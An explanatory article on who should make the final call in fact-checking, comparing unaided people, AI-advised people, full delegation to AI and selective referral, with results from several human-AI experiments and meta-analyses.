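# Who should make the final call in fact-checking: AI alone, or people working with AI

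## What are the ways to divide a fact-check between a person and an AI?

Fact-checking means finding out whether a factual statement is true and giving a verdict on it. Newspapers, independent organizations and online platforms have long relied on professionals for this, but there are now more statements than they can check. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes two responses. One is to use lay people, as the platform X does with Community Notes. The other is to automate the work, most recently with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone with claims to check can therefore use people, an AI, or both.

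The same choice arises when an AI wrote the statements being checked. Chatbots produce false sentences, and their developers need to know how often. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, treats checking such sentences as a test case for human oversight of AI in general.

What separates one mixture from another is who makes the final call, meaning the verdict that counts, whoever or whatever gives it.

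### Four arrangements

Jain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot why some lakes are green. The chatbot answers that algae flourish where phosphorus and nitrogen are abundant, and adds that "these elements act as fertilizers for algae." The fact-checking task is to decide whether that last claim is accurate.

An unaided person reads the statement, perhaps searches the web, and makes the final call without seeing any of the AI's output. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants see a statement and a link to a Google search on its subject, and use a slider to enter the probability that the statement is true. Anything above 50% counts as a verdict of "true".

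An advised human checks each claim with some of the AI's output on the screen. That output may be a single number, such as a 90% probability that the statement is true, or something much fuller. The assistant that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains how they bear on each claim, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. In their sample output, about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, it cites an adult's daily need of 40 mg and a content of 58.8 mg per 100 g of fruit, and gives the verdict "accurate" with 95% confidence. The person can accept, ignore or contradict any of this, and makes the final call on every claim. Psychologists had already studied this set-up with human advisors, under the name "judge-advisor framework". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes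 how researchers applied it to AI, with the AI as advisor and the person as judge.

Under full delegation, the AI makes the final call on every claim and no person intervenes, so the AI's verdict on the algae sentence stands. Some papers call this full automation.

Selective referral divides the claims between the AI and people. The AI assesses every claim, and a confidence threshold, fixed in advance, determines which ones go to a person for the final call. Suppose the threshold is 80%. The AI is 95% confident about the strawberry sentence, so its verdict stands. If it were only 60% confident about the algae sentence, a person would make the final call on that one, even if the AI had reached a different verdict. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how the claims are divided. People who receive referred claims may work unaided or see the AI's output, and Agarwal and colleagues test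 both versions. Other names for selective referral, or for close relatives of it, are hybridization, selective prediction, learning to defer and algorithmic triage.

Some rules also use the person's confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) includes one that takes the verdict of whichever side is more confident. Such a rule requires a person to judge every claim, so it saves no human work.

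### Scoring a verdict

Experimenters determine whether the person or the AI was right by comparing each answer with a reference label, the verdict they treat as correct. Papers also call this the "ground truth" or "golden label". Agarwal and colleagues took their labels from FEVEROUS, a public database of about 80,000 statements that annotators wrote from passages and tables in Wikipedia. A separate group of annotators marked each statement as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Jain and colleagues had three specially trained raters judge each sentence and used the majority verdict. People produced both sets of labels, and both contain some mistakes, which matter more as the AI gets better.

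Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference labels. It means little unless the reader also knows how many of the claims are true. Of the 41,969 FEVEROUS statements that Agarwal and colleagues kept, 65.4% are true, so a participant who answered "true" every time would be right about 65% of the time. Accuracy also depends on how a study scores uncertain answers. Jain and colleagues let raters say they could not confidently assess a sentence, and scored that answer as wrong.

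"Human accuracy" can mean the average score of individuals or the score of a majority vote, the most common verdict among several people on the same claim. If three people each have a 75% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. The gain is usually smaller in practice because people share misconceptions, but the result of a comparison between an AI and humans can still depend on which figure the experimenter used.

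### How sure is the AI?

Selective referral and many kinds of advice require a number for the AI's confidence. An assessment is the probability that a claim is true, while confidence is the probability that the verdict is right. An assessment of 10% yields the verdict "false" with 90% confidence. In general, if the assessment is x, the confidence is the larger of x and 1 − x.

One way to get an assessment is to look at the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes how probable every candidate is. Agarwal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the words "True or False:" followed by the statement, and retrieved the 20 likeliest next tokens with their probabilities. From these they computed

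raw score = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)).

If "true" has a probability of 60%, "false" has 20% and other words share the remainder, the raw score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The method does not suit newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer and do not readily return these probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked those models to state a probability in their replies, and found that the figures often looked rounded.

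Another way to measure the model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. The answers vary because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Jain and colleagues drew 50 samples per sentence, discarded those that failed an automatic format check, and took the majority verdict of the rest. The confidence was the share of the remaining samples that matched that verdict. If 33 samples pass the check and 20 of them are "accurate", the confidence is 61%. With only two possible verdicts, it cannot fall below 50%. Xu and colleagues drew 20 answers per question and computed both the share that agreed and the average confidence that the model reported for its winning answer.

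None of these numbers can be assumed to be calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often claims are true, so that 70% of the claims rated 70% likely to be true are true. An experimenter with enough labeled claims can correct uncalibrated scores. Agarwal and colleagues sorted their statements into 200 bins by raw score and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin. For example, if 68% of the statements with raw scores around 0.75 are true, their new score is 68%. Xu and colleagues fitted their correction on 40% of the items and reported results on the other 60%, to test whether it worked on items not used to make it.

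Calibration alone does not make an assessment useful. An AI that rated all of those FEVEROUS statements 65.4% likely to be true would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to tell the true statements from the false ones. A confidence threshold can help separate the AI's correct answers from its mistakes only if its confidence is noticeably lower on the claims it gets wrong.

### Following the AI too much or too little

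Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and one would have been right without it, and under-reliance means not following it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still do what it recommends.

The clearest way to measure reliance on AI is to ask people for an answer before they see its advice and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts outcomes this way, though it calls under-reliance "incorrect self-reliance".

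| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

Many experiments don't ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Jain and colleagues instead compare people who have the assistant with people who don't, and define over-reliance as how much worse the first group does on the sentences the AI gets wrong. Counting how often people agree with a wrong AI would not measure this, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. Raees and Papangelis, however, count any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance.

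### Two tests of success

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 of 100 claims right, a person advised by an AI gets 78, and the AI alone gets 85. From the same data, a researcher could correctly report either that AI advice raised accuracy by 8 points or that leaving the final call with a person lowered accuracy by 7 points compared with using the AI alone.

The AI was right on 85 of the 100 claims and wrong on 15. Suppose that the person working alone was right on 62 of those 85 and 8 of those 15, and that with the AI's advice the person is right on 73 of the 85 and 5 of the 15. The advice adds 11 correct verdicts and loses 3, for a net gain of 8. But the person still rejects 12 of the AI's correct verdicts and corrects only 5 of its errors, so the person with advice gets 7 fewer claims right than the AI alone.

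There are two tests of whether a combination of human and AI helps, and much of the literature uses the names given to them in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). A combination achieves human augmentation if it does better than the human alone. It achieves human-AI synergy, which other authors call complementarity, if it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. The advised human in the example passes the first test but fails the second.

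The first test is easy to pass with a strong AI. A person who copied every verdict without reading the claims would score 85, beating the unaided human by 15 points while contributing nothing. The second test is whether the person adds anything. In the example, the unaided human was right on 8 claims that the AI got wrong, so a person who always picked the correct verdict when the two differed would score 93. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of such claims the opportunity, and the share on which the AI was right and the unaided human wrong, here 23 claims, the risk. These figures don't show whether any workable rule can pick out the 8 without also picking up many of the 23.

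The right test depends on whether full delegation to the AI is a real option. Vaccaro and colleagues accept comparing human-AI teams with people alone where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and Agarwal and colleagues allow that society may also prefer people to make the final decisions in fact-checking. If a person will give the verdict anyway, the useful question is how much the AI's advice improves it. The AI's score on its own is still needed to tell how much accuracy, if any, is lost by having a person decide, but researchers often do not measure it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people alone in *AutoAnalysis*, a continually updated survey of experiments with generative AI, and only 171 included a score for the AI alone.

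### Why fact-checking, and what the experiments leave out

Fact-checking is a convenient task for comparing ways to divide work between a person and an AI. In the plan for their experiment, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) point out that a statement is either true or false, that databases with reference labels already exist, and that lay people can do the work. Researchers can therefore recruit thousands of participants online, which would be hard with radiologists. Fact-checking also has the same yes-or-no form as higher-stakes decisions, and they mention medical diagnosis, bail and screening job applicants.

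Professional fact-checking involves much more than the verdict. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for the field, lists nine stages: monitor, select, match, construct, gather, adjudicate, justify, correct and intervene. In an experiment on the final call, participants receive a finished claim, so the experiment covers roughly two of these stages, gathering evidence and adjudicating. Participants don't have to decide what is worth checking, defend the verdict to readers or revise it later.

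Leaving out selection also changes the mix of claims. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains that Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, and others like it look for claims worth checking, such as those that could do harm. Most of what they publish therefore concerns false or misleading claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count in which the American site PolitiFact rated 11% of its claims true or mostly true, and Snopes 29%. A participant who answered "true" when in doubt would do well on the FEVEROUS statements but badly on PolitiFact's. The false claims in automated benchmarks also differ in kind, because the builders make them by altering true ones. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports that some later collections, including MultiFC, use claims from fact-checking organizations instead.

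Experiments mostly leave out contested claims. Agarwal and colleagues removed the roughly 3% of statements labeled "not enough information", and they describe the rest as politically neutral. Jain and colleagues say there may be no good way to obtain reference labels in areas such as moral reasoning. Without these labels, an experimenter cannot apply either test of success.

The participants also differ from professional fact-checkers. Both teams recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Professionals might do better unaided and might also treat the AI's advice differently, so how lay people score against an AI is weak evidence of how a newsroom would score.

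## Does a person who decides with AI advice do better than the AI alone?

On average, a person who decides with AI advice does no better than the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* pooled 106 experiments that scored people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many tested several set-ups, which made 370 comparisons in all. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are almost entirely about people deciding with AI advice.

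The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues put them on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would fall at about the 41st percentile of the results from the better of the two alone. AI advice helped people, but on average it would have been better to use the stronger of the two alone.

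Results varied a lot around that average. On tasks that ask people to choose among fixed options, as a fact-check does, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On tasks that involve creating something, such as text or images, they did slightly better than either alone (0.19), but with only 34 comparisons, that could be chance. Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered more. The combination beat both when people were better alone (0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was better alone (−0.54).

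In one experiment in the collection, people with AI advice did better than the AI alone on one task but not on another. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, used the same interface on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When they classified pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When they looked for fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. The advice raised their score more on the reviews (14 points) than on the birds (9 points), but on the reviews they still scored below the AI.

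Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. A simpler reason may also be that people who have the final call and ignore all advice score the same as people alone. That would have matched the better score on the birds, where people beat the AI, but fallen 18 points short of it on the reviews, where the AI beat people. People who take some but not all of the good advice will therefore tend to outscore both people alone and the AI alone when people are better at the task, and to score below the AI when the AI is better.

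### Do the averages hold for newer AI?

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis are old by the standards of AI. Most used traditional systems built for one task, such as image classifiers, and none could have used a model released after June 2023. The results already seemed to be changing in the later studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, points out that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no average loss or gain.

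Another objection comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of all 74 papers. In most of the studies, participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable, for example because nobody told them whether their answers had been right. Studies that did give this feedback showed somewhat better results for people working with AI, though the evidence is tentative. If feedback does help, the average describes people who have just started using an AI, and may be too pessimistic about people who have worked with one for months. The objection would be weaker in fact-checking, where people may wait a long time to find out that a verdict was wrong, or never find out.

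Vaccaro and colleagues have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in their AutoAnalysis survey. AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 edition covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. On average, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The average loss therefore persisted when chatbots replaced classifiers, although the estimate of that loss rests on only 171 comparisons. The survey will always lag behind the newest models because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time.

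In 2024, only three experiments had split a task between people and the AI, too few to show a clear effect. In the new survey, splitting the task is associated with better results relative to both people alone and whichever of the two does better alone. Explanations from the AI made no measurable difference in 2024, but in the new survey they are associated with larger gains over people alone. Crowdworkers gain less from AI than other participants do. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory because experiments that share one feature often share others.

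Both meta-analyses compare the combination with whichever scored higher alone, the people or the AI. That standard is a little too high, because the higher score in a small experiment is partly luck, and an organization that has to choose between people and an AI in advance won't always choose the better one. Some of the average loss may therefore be a statistical artifact. But the same artifact affects the experiments in which people did better than the AI, and in those the combination still did better than either alone.

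### When people can look things up

A person with AI advice can beat a stronger AI by finding evidence that the AI did not have. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Chinese misinformation. They collected about 20,000 true and false claims, mostly from official websites that debunk rumors, and first tested 19 AI models on them without human help. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 76% on claims that appeared after its training data ended and 86% on older ones.

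Many of the models' mistakes were made-up facts. One model, for example, cited a police report as confirmation that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute, but the police had investigated and found that no such case existed. A web search could catch a mistake like this.

For the human part of the study, Guo and colleagues recruited 48 people, 12 at each of four levels of education, from elementary school to master's degree. At each level, three people worked alone, three could use the Chinese search engine Baidu, three could use GPT-4o, and three could use GPT-4o with web retrieval. They judged 140 claims, half from before November 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, and half from after. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts at the lowest and highest levels of education.

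| Who gave the verdict | Elementary school, older claims | Elementary school, newer claims | Master's students, older claims | Master's students, newer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 58.3 | 61.7 | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| Person with Baidu | 68.7 | 72.3 | 85.7 | 82.0 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 79.3 | 74.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
| Person with GPT-4o and web retrieval | 81.0 | 76.7 | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o alone | 78 | 71 | 78 | 71 |

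Every group that had GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and web retrieval raised the scores further. Guo and colleagues conclude that language models make better assistants than independent fact-checkers, but their data support a narrower conclusion. Master's students with Baidu and no AI beat GPT-4o by 8 points on the older claims and 11 on the newer ones, so much of their advantage came from the search engine. The study also didn't test GPT-4o with web retrieval but without a person, and with that tool GPT-4o might have done just as well as the highest-scoring people, who had it.

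The groups were also tiny. Only three elementary-school students had GPT-4o without the web, and they beat it by 1.3 points on the older claims, or about one claim in 70.

A study of court cases avoids the missing-baseline problem because it gave the people and the AI the same files. If someone is sued over a debt and does not respond, the court can rule for the plaintiff by default, but only after checking that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests for these default judgments a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators reviewed 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the plaintiff. Of these cases, 4% had a serious defect that should have prevented the ruling altogether.

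Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it retrieves the most relevant pages of the file, extracts quotations, and checks that they occur in the documents. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with the quotations as evidence. Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant, for up to ten minutes a case.

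Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right 88.4% of the time, the assistant alone 92.7%, and students with the assistant 93.7%. Assisted students also worked about a quarter faster. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the lead was not statistically significant. The assistant seems to have helped the students a lot, while their input added little or nothing to its accuracy.

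Accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who marked every requirement "satisfied" without opening a file would also have averaged about 94%. The number of defects caught is more informative. Based on the rates that Worledge and colleagues report, students alone caught 67 of 89 defects, and assisted students caught 75 while raising far fewer false alarms. Assisted review is probably an even larger improvement over the court's own practice, since the court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests, although six had serious defects. Worledge and colleagues compare assisted students with the assistant alone only on accuracy, so it is unclear whether the students caught defects that the assistant would have missed.

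### When people know different things

The clearest example of people and AI together doing better than AI alone comes from a quiz. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments with nine teams made up of 23 experienced players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. Before each round, every team picked two of sixteen AI agents as teammates. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

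On "bonus" questions, one of the game's two kinds, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw their two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then made the final call. Their answers can therefore be compared before and after AI advice. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, while an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. At least one of the two AIs was right on 77.6% of the questions, the highest score possible by choosing between them. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

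The players therefore beat AIs that could answer considerably more questions than they could on their own. On less than 4% of the questions, the players knew a right answer that neither AI had given. Mostly they recognized which of the answers in front of them was right. A quiz question contains many clues, so a player who could not have come up with a name may still recognize that it fits.

The players also seem to have known when they didn't know the answer. On about half of the questions, they had no answer or little confidence in the one they had, and in those cases they took an AI's answer 96% of the time. When their own answer was right, they kept it 98% of the time.

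Gor and colleagues report that, on average, over-reliance occurred in 1.7% of the cases where it could have happened, and under-reliance in 3.9%. But when the players started with a wrong answer and one of the two AIs agreed with it, they missed the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what one already believes. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own right answer more than 10% of the time. So a second AI opinion helped the players on most questions but made some mistakes much harder to correct.

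The AIs' stated confidence was almost no help in these disagreements, since players were right only about half the time when they relied on it. But they learned to judge the answers in other ways, and the share of disagreements in which teams picked the right AI rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. This fits the argument that most experiments give people too little time to learn.

"Tossup" questions tested something closer to full delegation. A moderator read progressively easier clues, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer that counted immediately. Humans were wrong on 20% of these attempts and AIs on 29%. A team could not overrule its AI teammate but could mute it for the rest of the game. One team did so after a question about a painting, where the answer was Christ and an AI interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence.

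Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and together the teams got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But their timing was poor. In 73% of cases they muted an AI too late, after it had lost them points. In another 18% they muted it too early, by an average of about ten questions in a 20-question game.

The tournament suited teams of people and AI, because its questions were written to be hard for both but to let the strengths of each make up for the gaps of the other. The scores are also not perfectly comparable, because a computer program graded the AIs' answers while human judges checked the teams'. This difference in grading could explain part of the teams' 4-point lead over the best possible choice between the two AIs, but it could hardly explain their 22-point lead over a random choice between them.

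### When people are already better

According to the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with AI should do well where people are better than the AI at the task. A large experiment on checking scientific research contradicts this. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues reported it in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, May 2026). They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. At seven events in 2024, each team had seven hours to check a published study in economics, political science or psychology.

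The teams had to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two robustness checks. Reproducing a result means running the original code on the original data and getting the published numbers. A robustness check is an extra analysis that tests whether a finding holds when the method changes. The organizers had already reproduced all the selected results with only minor adjustments, so every team had results that could be reproduced.

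Human-only teams could not use any AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT (GPT-4 and GPT-4o) as much or as little as they liked.

People in AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article or look at the data or code. Instead, they uploaded the files to ChatGPT, along with a picture of the table or figure to reproduce, and asked it what to do. ChatGPT was supposed to run the analysis in the programming language Python. If that failed, the team could run ChatGPT's code on its own computers, changing only details such as file locations. Brodeur and colleagues relied on the teams' honesty to enforce these rules.

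| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI-assisted teams did much better than AI-led teams at reproducing results and proposing checks. But they did not beat human-only teams at anything by a statistically significant margin, and they found fewer than half as many major errors, the kind that could affect a study's conclusions.

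There was little room to improve on the 94% reproduction rate, but that doesn't explain the results for finding errors. Across all three groups, teams missed about 85% of the errors the organizers knew of, so a useful assistant would have had many errors to find.

It is unclear why teams with access to ChatGPT found fewer major errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that researchers may have tried harder when the result depended on them alone, and shifted some of the responsibility to the AI when they had one. Participants became co-authors of the paper however well they did, so the rewards did not discourage this. But the AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT more found, if anything, more errors than those that used it less, though the groups were too small to be sure. In later interviews, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times show no such effect.

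In the AI-led teams, people still chose the prompts, moved the files and decided when to give up, so the result does not measure full delegation. ChatGPT also had to work in Python on studies originally done in Stata or R. Brodeur and colleagues treat 37% as a lower bound on what AI could do. The figure comes from 2024 chatbots that needed people to feed them files, so it can't be used to predict how an AI agent of late 2026 would do on the same studies. The finding about AI-assisted teams may also be out of date, since a better model might have pointed them to the errors they missed.

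### What separates the wins from the losses

The table sorts these results by whether the people or the AI did better alone, how expert the people were, and whether they had information the AI lacked. For the reproducibility study, it uses the AI-led teams' results in place of results for the AI alone.

| Task | Stronger alone | People | Information the AI lacked | Advised people against the stronger party |
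|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | AI, 73% to 55% | Crowdworkers | None | 4 points worse |
| Bird pictures | People, 81% to 73% | Crowdworkers | None | 9 points better |
| Chinese rumors, with GPT-4o only | AI, 71–78% to 58–62% | Elementary-school students | None | 1–3 points better |
| Chinese rumors, with GPT-4o and the web | People with Baidu, 82–86% to 71–78% | Master's students | Web pages | 2–5 points better |
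| Debt cases | AI, 93% to 88% | Trained law students | Pages that the AI did not retrieve | 1 point better, not significant |
| Quiz questions | AI, 59% to 43% | Expert players | Some answers | 22 points better |
| Reproducing research | People, 94% to 37% | Researchers | Direct view of the files | 3 points worse, not significant |

The 2024 meta-analysis found that combining people with AI helps where people are stronger and hurts where the AI is stronger. The results for the reviews, the birds and the master's students fit this rule. The quiz results don't, because people were weaker than the AI and made the final call, yet the combination did best by a wide margin. The results for reproducing research don't fit either, because people were much stronger than the AI but gained nothing from its help. The results for the debt cases and the elementary-school students also go against the rule,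 but by margins that could be due to chance.

Expertise explains some of the remaining differences in results. The quiz players were experts, and crowdworkers generally benefit less from AI. But the researchers were also experts, and crowdworkers did very well on the bird task. In the quiz, Gor and colleagues found that teams of middling skill best balanced accepting good advice with rejecting bad advice. One strong team ignored too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice.

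Extra information clearly helped with the Chinese rumors, where people could use a search engine to check events that GPT-4o had no information about. But people don't need extra information to do better than the AI, since the bird classifiers had the same pictures it did. Extra information isn't always enough either, since ChatGPT didn't help the researchers even though they could read everything.

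A better explanation may be how easily people could check the AI's answer. Quiz players could compare a name with the clues. Law students could click on a quotation to see the page it came from, and Worledge and colleagues suggest that assistants are most promising where verifying an answer takes less time than finding one. The text of a hotel review doesn't reveal whether the writer stayed there, so someone told that a review is fake can only decide whether to trust the AI. And if ChatGPT reports no errors in 500 lines of code, people have to read the code to find out whether it missed any.

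If this is right, advice on a factual claim should help more when it comes with evidence the person can judge than when it is only a verdict or probability. But there are only seven results, and an explanation devised after seeing them will naturally fit. The studies also differ in their models, tasks, incentives and time limits, any of which could have produced the pattern. To isolate the effect of who makes the final call, an experiment has to change only that and keep the statements, the AI and the type of participant the same, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did.

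## What happened when the arrangements were tested side by side on the same statements?

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who made the final call with the AI's advice were about as accurate as the AI alone. Selective referral, in which the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest, was more accurate than both, but by less than three percentage points.

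In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, always with the AI's assessment on the screen. Agarwal and colleagues used their answers to decide which statements to refer to people and to predict how accurate five arrangements would be. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants tried all five in random order, judging eight statements under each. The researchers had specified the arrangements and their thresholds in an amendment to their research plan dated August 20, so they could not adjust them afterwards to fit the results.

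### The statements, the people and the AI

The statements came from FEVEROUS, the database built from Wikipedia. Each annotator received four consecutive sentences or a table from a Wikipedia page and wrote three claims (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021). One used only that material, one added information from elsewhere in Wikipedia, and one altered an earlier claim, for example by negating it or swapping a name.

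The resulting claims are often long. One names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown*, the writer of the original story, and three of that writer's pen names. A claim counts as true only if the evidence supports every part of it, so one wrong pen name would make this one false. Even the trained annotators who chose the labels overlooked such details. When two of them judged the same claim, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.92 when both had picked the same evidence, so most disagreements arose from differences in the evidence they picked.

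Agarwal and colleagues started with 78,982 of these claims and discarded almost half, mostly because two automatic checks found spelling or grammar errors. The researchers also read 50 of the remaining claims. They disagreed with three labels and could not settle three other claims, so a perfect fact-checker would probably score somewhat below 100%.

The participants resembled US adults in age, sex and ethnicity. They earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, plus a chance at $20 that grew with the accuracy of the probabilities they entered. The instructions gave the share of true statements in the database and explained that the AI's assessments were calibrated, and a short quiz tested whether participants had understood. They could search the web. In stage 1, they spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement and reported using an outside source for 64% of the statements.

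After every statement, participants saw the correct answer next to their own and the AI's. Most experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did not give this feedback. But a typical stage 1 session lasted only 44 minutes, so participants had little time to learn from the feedback.

The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced it as the company's new flagship on May 13, two months before stage 1, so participants were working with one of the best models of the time. Some may also have consulted their own chatbot, but in surveys from around that time, fewer than 10% of Prolific users reported doing so often.

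### When is a person more accurate than the AI?

Agarwal and colleagues defined V(x) as the probability that a person reaches the right verdict on a statement after seeing x, the AI's assessment of it. They estimated V(x) by fitting a smooth curve to the 45,030 verdicts from stage 1.

Because the AI's assessments are calibrated, its own accuracy at each x equals its confidence, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. For example, of 100 statements with x = 0.24, 24 are true, so an AI that answers "false" to all of them gets 76 right. The table compares this accuracy with the estimates of V(x) at five points.

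| AI's assessment, x | AI alone, max(x, 1 − x) | Person who sees x, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.65 | 65% | 67% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

At x = 0.5, the AI's verdict is no more accurate than a coin toss. Participants could learn nothing useful from the number, but they could look things up. They were right 62% of the time, so involving a person clearly helps on these statements.

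A participant who always copied the AI's verdict would have been right on 81 of 100 statements. The participants were right on 79, so they must have overruled the AI on some statements and been wrong more often than right when they did. Moehring told Peter Krass in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it rated a statement 95% likely to be true.

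To get the best accuracy, then, whoever designs the system should give each statement to the side that does better at that x. The highest accuracy available at each x is

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x},

where V(x) stands for referring the statement to a person, x for letting the AI answer "true", and 1 − x for letting it answer "false". The curve for people crosses the AI's at x = 0.33 and x = 0.69. The rule that follows is to refer a statement if x lies between 0.33 and 0.69, and otherwise to let the AI's verdict stand. In terms of confidence, the AI must be at least 67% sure to call a statement false and at least 69% sure to call it true. GPT-4o was less sure than that about roughly 45% of the statements.

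Over all the statements in stage 1, participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%. These averages are close because two differences almost cancel out. The curves imply that people beat the AI by roughly 4 points on the statements in the middle range and trailed it by roughly 3 points on the others. Selective referral can keep the gain and avoid the loss by sending people only the statements in the middle range.

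### Should people see the AI's number?

The designer also has to decide whether people who receive a referred claim see the exact assessment, a rough version of it, or none of it. Testing every possibility would take endless experiments, but the shape of V determines what to show.

V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. If people see the exact assessments for 100 statements with x = 0.24 and 100 with x = 0.81, they get about 73 and 79 right, or 152 of 200. If they see only the average, about 0.53, for all 200 statements, V is about 63%, so they get about 125 right, which is 27 fewer. Because V is convex, replacing exact assessments with their average can never raise accuracy, so the best policy is to show the exact number on every statement that a person decides.

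How much this helps depends on how strongly the curve bends. Between 0.33 and 0.69 it is almost flat. If people see the exact numbers for 100 statements with x = 0.50 and 100 with x = 0.65, they get about 62 and 67 right, or 129 of 200. If they see only the average, they get about 128. Agarwal and colleagues therefore predicted that the AI's number would be useful to people who had to decide every statement and nearly useless to people who received only the doubtful ones.

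The estimated curve is only approximately convex. A statistical test found no evidence against the true curve being convex (p = 0.96), though this doesn't prove that it is. V could have a different shape in other settings, for instance if people stopped checking whenever the AI seemed confident.

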